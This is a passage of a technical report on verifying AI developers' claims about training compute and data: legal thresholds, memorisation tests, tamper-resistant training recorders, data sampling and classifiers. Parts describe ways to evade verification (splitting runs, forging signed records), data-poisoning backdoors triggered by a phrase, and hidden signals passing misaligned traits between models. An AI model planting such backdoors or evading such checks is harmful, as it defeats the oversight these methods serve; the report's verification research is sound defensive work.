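- If the real model has wider layers than declared, its weight matrices have different shapes, and the Merkle tree over the weights doesn't match the declaration. Asking the Prover to open the tree at one position is enough to expose this. Extra layers would break the committed link between the last declared layer and the model's output, and would also increase the traffic between machines.
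- If the Prover trained on α times as much data as it committed to, only 1/α of the steps used committed data. Q random checks would catch this with probability 1 − (1/α)^Q. A Verifier needs 2 checks for a 99% chance of detecting ten times the declared data, 7 checks for twice the data, and 49 checks for 10% more.
- If the Prover ran more steps than declared, a device on the network that connects the machines would record too many exchanges of gradients.

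Checking these points on a $100 million training run would cost about $15,000 to $25,000, according to the paper's estimates. Checking everything about the training procedure might cost a Verifier $7 million to $14 million.

A full proof of a single step would cost about $14,000 for a model of this size, so proving a million steps would cost about $14 billion. The Prover can therefore prove only a sample. For the other steps, the counter's total depends on the public record having one entry per step and on the sampled steps being representative. The paper discusses a version that would cover every step but doesn't present it as ready to use.

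Nobody has built the system yet. The current design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres, all of which matter for today's leading models.

### What the count for one run leaves out

An exact figure for one run can be much lower than the compute that went into the model. For this reason, the EU's threshold applies to cumulative compute. The European Commission asks developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It then gives examples of what they should include and what they may leave out:

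| Work outside the reported run | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Earlier training of the weights that the run started from | Yes |
| Training of other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Writing synthetic training data that isn't public | Yes, including data the developer discarded |
| Writing synthetic data that is public | No |
| Failed experiments and research from which only people learned | No |
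| Training a larger model from which this one was distilled | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Testing the model | No |

**Split runs and undeclared starting models.** If a Prover reports a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP as four runs of 9.5 × 10²⁴, each is below the EU's threshold, but the total for the last run is still 3.8 × 10²⁵ because the compute used to train its starting weights counts. A Verifier can enforce this rule, and detect an undeclared starting model, because starting weights must come from a public random-number generator.

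A company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore add 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which on its own exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and still not meet this criterion. But the criterion is only indicative, so it doesn't settle every case.

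Erben and colleagues had suggested a more lenient rule for models built from several others, which would count only the compute of the largest. Ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, combined into one mixture-of-experts model, would then count as 10²⁵ FLOP. They acknowledged that developers might use this rule to hide compute. The Commission's rule gives 10²⁶ FLOP, which closes that loophole but probably overstates how much the combination improves the model.

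The legal compute figure leaves out abandoned runs. This is reasonable if the aim is to estimate what the model can do, since a failed run contributes nothing to its weights. But a developer may use more compute on experiments than on the final run, so the figure doesn't measure the total compute used to develop the model.

Suppose a developer uses a model with 405 billion weights to write 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, keeps the best trillion, and trains a model with 70 billion weights on those. The transcript of the training run shows 6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Writing the data took 2 × 405 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ = 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the data isn't public, the official total includes both and is 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 20 times the figure for the run.

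A Verifier will struggle to enforce this rule with the transcript alone. The transcript contains the text that the model trained on, but it doesn't record who wrote that text or include what the developer discarded. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving synthetic data out partly because it is hard to detect, though they noted that the AI Act lists generating such data among the activities that count.

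The small model in this example is trained by distillation, which means it learns from a larger model. The larger model's own training may have taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but none of that counts towards the small model's total. This seems to be the biggest gap in the rules, because the small model can gain much of the larger one's ability. If the larger model's training counted in full, though, every small model that learned from it would exceed the threshold, however weak. Erben and colleagues don't know of a reliable way to calculate how much of the larger model's training should count towards the small one's total.

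In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, often called rollouts, and then trains on some of them. If it trains on one answer in ten, it writes ten tokens for each token it trains on. Writing takes 2 FLOP per weight per token and training takes 6, so the 6ND rule would capture only 6 of every 26 FLOP, or 23% of the total. The imbalance was far greater in AlphaGo Zero, the system that taught itself to play Go. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing a move by searching through possible games took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on that move took about 10¹¹. They argue that the compute used to generate such games should count, because the games were tailored to the model's current ability and would be much less useful for training another model. Rollouts also count under the Commission's rule on discarded synthetic data.

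A transcript of reinforcement learning should record every rollout, including the ones the model didn't train on. Otherwise, the Verifier can replay all the weight updates correctly and still miss most of the compute.

### Legal thresholds in December 2026

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Its rules for general-purpose models already apply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

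A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know that a model will reach it before pretraining begins, once they have committed the chips and money. The first official figure is therefore a forecast, which a transcript could later confirm or correct.

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, so an authentic count below the threshold doesn't rule out the extra duties.

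California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Integer operations also count, so a developer can't avoid the law by training with integers. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

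President Biden also used a threshold of 10²⁶ in an executive order he signed in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Llama 3.1 405B is below both American thresholds.

### How well does compute track capability?

Compute is most strongly linked to pretraining loss. Erben and colleagues cite an analysis of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute clearly tended to have a lower loss. Compute also helps to predict average scores across many benchmarks, though less well. It is a poor guide to a model's performance on a particular task, which is often what a regulator most needs to know.

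Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make total compute an even less reliable guide to capability. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion weights went from 45% to 68% on a school mathematics test after further training that used about 2% of its original compute. Such gains can be narrow, and small models still seem worse at applying their reasoning to new subjects. But DeepSeek's R1, a much larger model, also gained a lot of reasoning ability from post-training that used about 20% of its total compute. An extra FLOP of reinforcement learning can evidently add much more capability than an extra FLOP of pretraining, but both count equally in a single total.

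Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that pretraining still uses the largest share of training compute, although reinforcement learning is becoming more important. A Verifier would learn more from a compute total for each stage than from a single overall total, and the stage totals are easy to calculate from an authentic transcript.

Erben and colleagues also suggest that if a model performs unusually well for its declared compute, the regulator should investigate whether the developer left something out. Such a result could be a useful reason to inspect, but it would be weak evidence of a false report, because better data or methods would produce the same result.

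Regulators should lower a compute threshold as training methods improve if they want it to match a fixed level of capability, but raise it if they want it to pick out the most advanced models. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate it increases tenfold in 17 to 20 months. Erben and colleagues prefer to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since regulators can examine only so many, and in 2025 they recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. The drawback is that models just below the threshold would become more capable every year.

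## Was the model trained on all the declared data and nothing else?

A compute count shows how much data a model processed, but a Verifier may also want to know which data. A Prover could misreport this by declaring data it never used (data subtraction) or by using data it never declared (data addition).

A Prover might skip some of the declared data to save compute, or take credit for safety training that it didn't do. It might also leave data undeclared to hide that it trained on copyrighted books, code for exploiting security flaws, or the questions of a test that the model will later take. Outsiders usually can't rule out that a model was trained on test questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) examined 30 models in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, and only 9 came with information on how much the training data overlapped with the test data.

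Adding undeclared data is harder to detect than leaving out declared data. A Verifier can check for omissions by picking declared documents at random and testing whether the model shows traces of them. It can't test for undeclared documents this way because it doesn't know what they are.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license training data to AI developers and suggests planting secret pairs of inputs and answers in the data. If a model gives the secret answers, its developer almost certainly used the trust's data, but may have used other data too. To show that the developer used nothing else, Chan and colleagues need evidence from the training run itself, including a check that the starting weights didn't come from secret earlier training.

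### Why testing the finished model is not enough

If the Verifier suspects that the Prover used a particular document, it can test whether the finished model predicts that document unusually well. These tests, known as membership inference, work badly on large language models. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. The best had an average score of 0.68, which means that, given one text the model had trained on and one it hadn't, the test would pick the training text about 68% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

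Some earlier tests seemed to do much better, but in many of those experiments the texts the model had seen were also older than the unseen ones, or came from different sources. As *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains, a test can then score well by distinguishing old texts from new ones. Shi and colleagues avoided this by matching the seen and unseen texts in wording, and where possible in date and quality. When they deliberately undid the matching, some scores changed by as much as 0.42.

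Testing a whole dataset at once is more promising, because weak traces in many documents add up. But a test that finds no trace doesn't show that the Prover left the dataset out. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that can give positive evidence that a dataset was left out. Ranking documents by how hard they are to predict tends to give similar results across language models. Training a model on the documents disturbs this ranking, because the hardest ones become easier.

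1. The Verifier finds a reference model that can't have seen the dataset, for instance because it is older.
2. It trains a copy of the reference model on the dataset, while also teaching the copy to imitate the model under investigation.
3. It ranks the documents by difficulty for all three models.
4. If the investigated model's ranking is closer to the original reference model's than to the copy's, this is evidence that the model did not train on the dataset.

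In the main experiment, the test correctly cleared four models that had not trained on any of eight datasets, and it did not clear a fifth model that had trained on part of each. But with either of two smaller reference models, the test wrongly cleared the fifth model on three of the four datasets tried, so a Prover should not be free to choose the reference model. The method also assumes that the Prover used either all of the dataset or none of it.

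More generally, Su and colleagues point out that watermarks and other evidence in a model's behaviour can show that someone used certain data, but not that they followed the declared training process. A Verifier with a training transcript has much better evidence, because it can examine the model as it was just after training on each document.

### Models briefly memorise what they have just seen

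When a model trains on a document, its loss on that document drops by more than its loss on similar documents. Most of this advantage then fades as training continues. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* turns this into a test of whether the Prover really used the declared data. For a document d and a checkpoint W, it defines memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss of W on the validation set − loss of W on d

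A high value means that the model predicts d better than it predicts held-out text. Some documents are simply easy, though, so the test looks at how much memorisation changed over the segment in which the Prover says it used d. If Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the checkpoints before and after segment i, the memorisation delta is

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose that over one segment the loss on d falls from 3.10 to 3.01, while the average validation loss falls from 3.00 to 2.99. Memorisation rises from −0.10 to −0.02, so the delta is 0.08. The loss on d fell by 0.09, but 0.01 of that was general improvement.

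A single delta is very noisy, so the Verifier computes deltas for a random sample of perhaps 1% of the segment's documents, and for held-out documents, whose deltas should average about zero. If the declared documents have no higher deltas than the held-out ones, the model probably didn't train on them in that segment.

The test of the data order uses the same deltas. If the documents assigned to a segment belong to it, more than half of them should have a delta above the median for documents from the whole run. If the order is wrong, each document has a 50% chance of being above the median, and the probability that at least 70 of 100 sampled documents are above it is about 1 in 25,000.

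Other research supports the basic effect. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted special batches at nine points in a training run. The loss on each batch changed sharply just after the model trained on it, then drifted back to the level of a model not trained on it. In *Hubble* (2025), memorisation of passages repeated 256 times similarly peaked after the last repetition and then declined. Most of the trace of an early document has gone by the end of training, which helps explain why tests on finished models do so badly.

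Training data does leave a faint trace in the finished model. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models predict documents from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 12 billion weights. For all but six, the match with the original training order had at most about a 1 in 100 million probability of arising by chance. The pattern only shows up across many documents, so it is better evidence of where a model came from than of whether it was trained on a particular text.

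### How much of the declared data could the Prover have skipped?

The memorisation test can also give an upper bound on the share of a segment's data that the Prover left out. The Verifier first finds the delta that, say, 10% of held-out documents fall below. If the model trained on the declared documents, far fewer than 10% of them should fall below it, because training raises their deltas. The Verifier then calculates

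λ = share of declared documents below the threshold ÷ share of held-out documents below it

Suppose the Prover skipped a share κ of the declared documents. The skipped ones should behave like held-out documents, so 10% of them fall below the threshold. Let q be the share of the used documents that fall below it. The overall share is then

(1 − κ) × q + κ × 10%

This is at least κ × 10%, so λ is at least κ. The Prover therefore skipped at most a share λ, apart from sampling error.

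If q is 1% and the Prover skipped nothing, λ is 0.1. If it skipped half the documents, 5.5% fall below the threshold and λ is 0.55. The bound is slightly too high in both cases because a few of the documents the Prover did train on also have low deltas.

A high λ gives the Verifier a reason to replay that segment, but it doesn't prove that the Prover skipped anything, since the documents may just have left a weak trace. The bound relies on skipped documents looking like held-out ones. A skipped document that is nearly identical to a used one may have a high delta, so the bound could be too low for data with many near-copies.

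### What the memorisation experiments found

In the main experiments, the researchers trained GPT-2 for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass through the dataset, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights.

In the honest GPT-2 run, memorisation of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint straight after that segment. The pattern disappeared when the researchers paired the checkpoints with a different data order. A run that went through the same data twice also showed the pattern.

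To test for subtraction, they left out 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data. With 1% of the data and 20 random seeds, the bound was close to zero when nothing was left out and consistently higher otherwise, even when only 5% was missing.

The bound was too loose to be useful for the smallest Pythia model but worked well for the two larger ones. For the 1-billion-weight model, it was still only about 0.05 with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, so a Prover may not need to save checkpoints very often. Memorisation was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but remained clear in the largest model. The trend with size is encouraging, although leading models are hundreds of times larger than any tested.

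The test takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. For each segment, the Verifier makes four loss measurements, each on a sample 1% the size of the segment's data: two on declared documents (at the checkpoints before and after the segment), one on documents from elsewhere in the run, and one on held-out documents. Measuring a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same data, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%. Checking a run that used $100 million of compute would cost about $1.3 million, plus any replays.

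### Undeclared data leaves other traces

The memorisation test doesn't detect added data. In the GPT-2 experiment with 5% added computer code, replay detected the code, but the memorisation test showed nothing unusual because the model still memorised the declared documents. The memorisation test also showed nothing unusual when the researchers added 50% more web text to a segment.

The extra data did make the weights move further than in neighbouring segments, so a Verifier can use this movement to choose which segment to replay. Replay also detected about 3% extra data in one segment of the smallest Pythia model's training run.

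A Prover might replace declared data with undeclared data, so that the total amount is right and the weights move a normal distance. The subtraction test may then detect that the declared documents are missing.

The memorisation test helps detect another way to hide undeclared training, which is to present two runs as one. The record begins with checkpoints from a run on the declared data and continues with checkpoints from a different run that used undeclared data. Where the two runs meet, the weights jump and the model's weak memorisation of earlier segments disappears. When the researchers joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, both signs were clear.

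These methods can miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments, so according to the paper they can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. The methods also don't fully extend to reinforcement learning, where the Prover can't derive the seed from the data.

### Training Witnesses: a record of every update

Liu and Sharma try to close this gap by recording every update while training is under way. A program on the Prover's computers, which can be called the recorder, does the following at each step:

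1. It takes fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state, and hashes the batch.
2. The Prover's software carries out the update.
3. The recorder takes fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
4. It uses a hash of the record so far to decide whether to check this update. In the experiments, the chance was 1%.
5. If it checks the update, it restores the previous state, runs the declared training program on the declared batch, and compares the results.
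6. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one. It uses a new signing key for each entry.

The state after one update must match the state before the next, so the Prover can't insert an undeclared update between two entries. To use undeclared data, it would have to pass off an update on that data as an update on the declared batch. Each false update would have a 1% chance of being checked, and the Prover would learn whether it will be checked only after committing to the result.

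If k updates are false, the chance that the recorder checks at least one is 1 − 0.99^k. This is 1% for one false update, 50% for 69, and 95% for about 300.

Checking single updates is much more likely to catch undeclared data than replaying long segments when that data is concentrated in one place. Suppose a run has 100 segments of 1,000 steps, and the Prover used undeclared data for 300 steps in one of them. If the Verifier replays one random segment, it repeats 1% of the training and has a 1% chance of picking the segment with the undeclared data. The recorder also repeats about 1% of the training, but because it checks single updates, it has a 95% chance of checking at least one of those 300 steps.

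The recorder can do this without saving a full checkpoint at every step, because it checks the update immediately, while it can still recover the previous state. It also uses the same chips as the original update, which avoids most of the hardware differences that make replay difficult elsewhere.

A backdoor whose documents all fit into one batch would still escape 99% of the time.

### How the weight fingerprints work

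Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the recorder first compresses them. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result. Anyone with the final weights can repeat this calculation and check that the hash is in the record.

Compression loses information, so two different sets of weights can in principle have the same fingerprint. Liu and Sharma prove that two such sets can't differ in only a few places. If the narrow matrix has 10 columns, changing a row of weights without changing the fingerprint requires altering at least 11 weights in that row.

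The mathematical guarantee is still weak for edits that change neither the fingerprint nor the optimizer's state. When the recorder checks an update containing such an edit, the proof relies on it comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the edit affects only a few rows of a large model, that weight is probably not one of those altered. Ordinary training on undeclared data is easier to catch because, with common optimizers, it also changes the running averages of past gradients, which the recorder compares in full.

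Experiments suggest that the fingerprint detects more than it is guaranteed to. Liu and Sharma used an optimization program to search for changes to a 100-million-weight model that would alter its answers on chosen texts but not its fingerprint. The fingerprint detected every change they report from this search.

### Looking up a single document

For each batch, the recorder stores a short hash of every sequence of L consecutive tokens, where L is a fixed length. With tokens written as numbers t₁ to t_L, the hash is

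h = t₁ × a^(L−1) + t₂ × a^(L−2) + … + t_L (mod p)

Here a is a fixed number, p is a large prime, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after division by p. This kind of hash is quick to update as the program moves through the text one token at a time.

To find out whether the Prover used a document, the Verifier calculates the same hashes for the document and searches the record for them. A match indicates that the declared batches contained that sequence of L tokens, with a small chance of a false match because two different sequences can have the same hash. If there is no match, the declared batches contained no sequence of L tokens from the document. If the record is also complete, the model didn't train on any such sequence during the run.

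This is a much more definite answer than a test on the finished model can give. But it applies only to exact wording, so a translation or thorough paraphrase wouldn't match.

An exact search of the training data can also miss text that the model can reproduce. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected sequences of 50 tokens that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of the sequences. Some of these had near-copies in the remaining data, and others were predictable patterns such as counting. When they also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

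A publisher who wants to know whether a model can reproduce its articles should therefore also ask for a search for near-copies. That search requires access to the data, not just these hashes.

### Tests and overheads

When Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed training data, the system detected nearly every change large enough to be a serious attempt at poisoning the model. The detection rates closely matched the predictions. Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the training run, so these tests don't show how well the system would catch a change confined to a few updates.

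For the largest model, which has 2 billion weights, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. Bit-exact training slowed Open-1B far more. The extra time comes mainly from copying the optimizer's state and writing the record, not from the checks themselves.

These measurements covered about 100 million tokens of training on two GPUs, so the overhead on thousands of GPUs is hard to predict. The system slows training least when the GPUs spend a lot of time waiting for data from each other, as they often do in large clusters, but coordinating thousands of recorders could cause new delays.

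The Verifier can read through the record with a program that runs on a single processor core and does not keep the whole record in memory. The Verifier does not have to repeat the training on GPUs.

### What the Verifier has to assume

The recorder runs on the Prover's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the Prover controls everything else on them. The recorder's signing keys must therefore stay secret from the Prover. If the Prover could extract the keys or alter the recorder unnoticed, it could sign a false record of any run.

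The system protects the keys with obfuscated software, which is deliberately written to be very hard to understand or modify. It also tries to detect changes to the surrounding Python code, but Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort". Their security proof assumes a stronger method, such as a cryptographic proof that the recorder ran correctly. They measured speed with the obfuscated version, so nobody has yet shown that a system with the full guarantee would be as fast.

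As a small test, Liu and Sharma asked the AI model Kimi K3 to reverse-engineer the software and produce a convincing false record. It hadn't succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence of security against a company or state, which could put many experts and stronger AI models to work for months. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that they haven't carried out a professional security audit.

Liu and Sharma also assume that the Prover can't hide much undeclared information in the initial weights and optimizer state, which the Verifier can see at the start of the record. For pretraining, the Verifier can enforce this by requiring starting weights from a public generator. For fine-tuning, the starting weights are an already trained model, and even a perfect record of the fine-tuning would reveal nothing about the data used to train that model. The Prover would need a separate proof for the earlier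 run.

The declared training program could also contain hidden data. The recorder limits this by measuring the size of the compiled program, since a program containing a large dataset would be suspiciously big.

Finally, the Prover must not be able to repeat a run until the random checks happen to miss its false updates. Liu and Sharma therefore allow one attempt per registration and treat an abandoned run as a failure. Large runs often crash for innocent reasons, so a practical version would need a rule for resuming them that doesn't give a dishonest Prover another attempt.

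### Comparing the two methods

| | Memorisation test | Training Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data that the Prover skipped | Estimates an upper bound for each segment | 1% chance of a check for each false update |
| Undeclared data | Not detected without replay | 1% chance of a check for each false update |
| Whether the Prover used a given document | Too noisy for one document | Exact search of the record |
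| Cost to the Prover | Saving checkpoints and fixing the data order | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Cost to the Verifier | 1.3% of training compute, plus replays | Reading the record on an ordinary processor |
| What the Verifier must see | Data, code and checkpoints | The record, starting state and final weights |
| Who has to trust whom | The Prover trusts the Verifier with its secrets | The Verifier trusts software on the Prover's computers |
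| Use on a run that has already finished | Possible if the checkpoints and data order survive | Not possible |

Trust is probably the most important factor in choosing between these methods. In a treaty between rival states, a Prover would have strong reasons to attack the recorder, and the Verifier might never detect a successful attack. Memorisation tests and replay on a trusted cluster seem safer there, even though they need more computing and more access. The recorder is better suited to cases where a Prover has less to gain by cheating, such as Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard for research models.

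A Verifier could also use both the recorder and memorisation tests. The recorder would cover every update, and the tests, run on a few saved checkpoints, would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the recorder's keys.

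## What do random samples show about the content of the data?

Once a Verifier accepts that a committed dataset is the one the Prover used for training, it can ask what the dataset contains. The training data of a leading model is far too large for people to read. A random sample of a few thousand documents is enough to measure what is common in the data, but it reveals very little about what is rare.

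### Drawing and opening the sample

The Prover first commits to the dataset with a Merkle root and declares how many documents it contains. The Verifier draws random positions only after both steps. For each position, the Prover supplies the document and the hashes needed to check it against the root.

A Prover could still bias the sample by claiming to have lost a document it wants to hide and asking for another draw. In the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the Verifier therefore treats any item the Prover can't open as a failed check and doesn't draw a replacement.

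Drawing documents at random gives a short forum post the same chance of being selected as a whole book. If a rule concerns the share of tokens, the Verifier should instead draw random token positions and open the document containing each one. This requires the Prover to commit to the documents' lengths as well.

### How much a clean sample rules out

Common content is easy to measure. If 360 of 3,000 sampled documents are computer code, code makes up about 12% of the documents in the dataset, give or take 1.2 percentage points. The same sample gives the shares of the main languages, and of different licences if the Prover committed to each document's licence along with its text.

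The formula for segment replay also applies to prohibited content. If a fraction q of the documents is prohibited, n random draws include at least one prohibited document with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is about 95% when n is 3/q. A Verifier that finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that q is below 3/n.

The table shows this for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the one used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At an assumed average of 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus contains 15 billion documents.

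| Clean samples | Upper bound on the prohibited share | Documents that could remain | Tokens that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 million | 15 billion |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 150,000 | 150 million |
| 3 million | one in a million | 15,000 | 15 million |

The bound on the share doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so 3,000 samples are as informative about 15 billion documents as about 15 million. But the same share of a larger corpus is more text.

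At two minutes per document, one person could read 3,000 documents in 100 hours. Three million would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work, so a program has to do most of the reading.

### When a classifier does the reading

A classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, here "prohibited" and "harmless", and it makes two kinds of error. Let s be the share of prohibited documents that it flags and f the share of harmless documents that it flags by mistake. The expected share of flagged documents is

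p = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Missing some prohibited documents weakens the bound only moderately if the Verifier knows how common misses are. If people check every flagged document and find none that is prohibited, the prohibited share q is below 3/(s × n), where s is the share of prohibited documents that get flagged and n is the number of samples. With s at 80%, 3,000 samples limit q to 0.125%, compared with 0.1% if there were no misses.

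False positives are a bigger problem for rare content. If one document in a million is prohibited and f is 1%, a sample of 3 million would contain about three prohibited documents and 30,000 false positives, which people would need 1,000 hours to check. Without these checks, the Verifier can only estimate q from the flagged share, and a small uncertainty about f can then change the estimate a lot. A flagged share of 1% could mean that f is 1% and nothing is prohibited, or that f is 0.9% and about 0.13% of the documents are prohibited.

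Even good classifiers have this problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built one that recognises medical documents with an F1 score of 0.94, which combines the share of medical documents found with the share of flags that are correct. If both shares are 94% on a test set that is half medical, the classifier wrongly flags about 6% of the non-medical documents. At that rate, in a corpus where only one document in 1,000 is medical, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

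A classifier can also label a document correctly but miss important content within it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase.

If the Verifier has access to all the data on a trusted cluster, it can run the classifier on every document instead of a sample. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this to remove text related to biological threats from a training set (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025). They first searched for keywords, then had a small language model review documents containing at least two of them. The review took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, for models trained on 550 billion tokens. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take the same GPUs about 40 days.

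A full scan removes the sampling error but not the classifier's own errors, which random samples can still measure. If people read 3,000 random documents that the classifier passed and find nothing prohibited, they can conclude that at most 0.1% of the documents it passed are prohibited.

### The data-content attestation

A Prover may refuse to let the Verifier see any documents. For this case, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a data-content attestation, which works as follows:

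1. Before training, the Prover commits to a claim, for example that a particular public classifier flags less than 3% of the dataset.
2. The Verifier draws random positions in the committed dataset.
3. The Prover gives a zero-knowledge proof that the documents at those positions belong to the dataset and that the classifier gave the stated results on them.
4. A formula called the Hoeffding bound extends the result from the sample to the whole dataset.

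With a flagged share of p̂ in the sample, the Hoeffding bound for the flagged share of the whole dataset is

p ≤ p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) ÷ (2n) )

where δ is the accepted probability of error. For 3,000 samples and a δ of 5%, the added margin is 2.2 percentage points. If the classifier flags 0.5% of the sample, it flags at most 2.7% of the dataset, so the Prover's claim of less than 3% passes.

The Hoeffding bound is a poor choice for rare content. If the classifier flags none of the 3,000 samples, the Hoeffding upper bound on the share is 2.2%, whereas the 3/n rule gives 0.1%. The Verifier would need 1.5 million samples to lower the Hoeffding bound to 0.1%, and 1.5 trillion to lower it to one in a million, which is 100 times the number of documents in the corpus. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for any share, including shares near one half, where samples vary most. An exact calculation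 from the same samples would give the tighter bound.

The attestation also covers only what the classifier flags. Since the classifier is public, a Prover could choose or reword documents so that they pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that hidden meaning in the data is harder to detect than undeclared compute and needs denser sampling. They expect a content check to need closer to 500 random challenges, while a handful would be enough to check a compute limit.

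### A few hundred documents can change a model

Amounts of data much smaller than a bound of one in a million can matter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into the data to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

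For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the other documents averaged 1,000 tokens, about one document in a million was harmful. A Verifier would then have needed to sample 3 million documents for a 95% chance of drawing a harmful one.

If 250 documents were also enough in a corpus of 15 billion, they would be one in 60 million. The Verifier would then need 180 million samples for a 95% chance of including one of them, and 3 million samples would give only a 5% chance. Nobody has published an experiment at that scale, and writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, so the number for a more useful backdoor could be different. But if the number stays roughly constant, a random sample of a given size becomes less likely to include one of these documents as training sets grow.

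The timing of the harmful data may matter too. Souly and colleagues gave a model with 6.9 billion weights a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the harmful examples. A Verifier might therefore want to sample the last part of the data more densely.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of harmful examples mattered far more than their share of the data. But fine-tuning datasets are often small enough for the Verifier to check in full.

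Checking every document helps only if someone recognises the harmful ones. A simple filter could probably have found the harmful documents in the pretraining experiment, because they contained long stretches of random tokens, but other backdoors could rely on text that looks normal.

### Traits hidden in generated data

Data can influence a model even when nothing in it looks wrong. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

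More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student in this way. One teacher had learned to write insecure code, which made it misbehave in other areas. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number sequences it wrote. The student still gave answers rated as misaligned about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of normal teachers. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, even after the researchers removed wrong solutions and any visible sign of misalignment.

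A reader doesn't seem able to spot the signal, so a Verifier could open every document and not find it. When Cloud and colleagues put the same data in a model's prompt instead of training the model on it, the model's preferences didn't change. The effect also appeared only when the teacher and student came from the same base model or from closely matched ones, which suggests that the signal isn't in the meaning of the text.

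Researchers dispute how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied it in open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of a certain size, which differed from animal to animal, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same introductory prompt as the fine-tuning, but in 13% without that prompt. The rate before fine-tuning was 9%.

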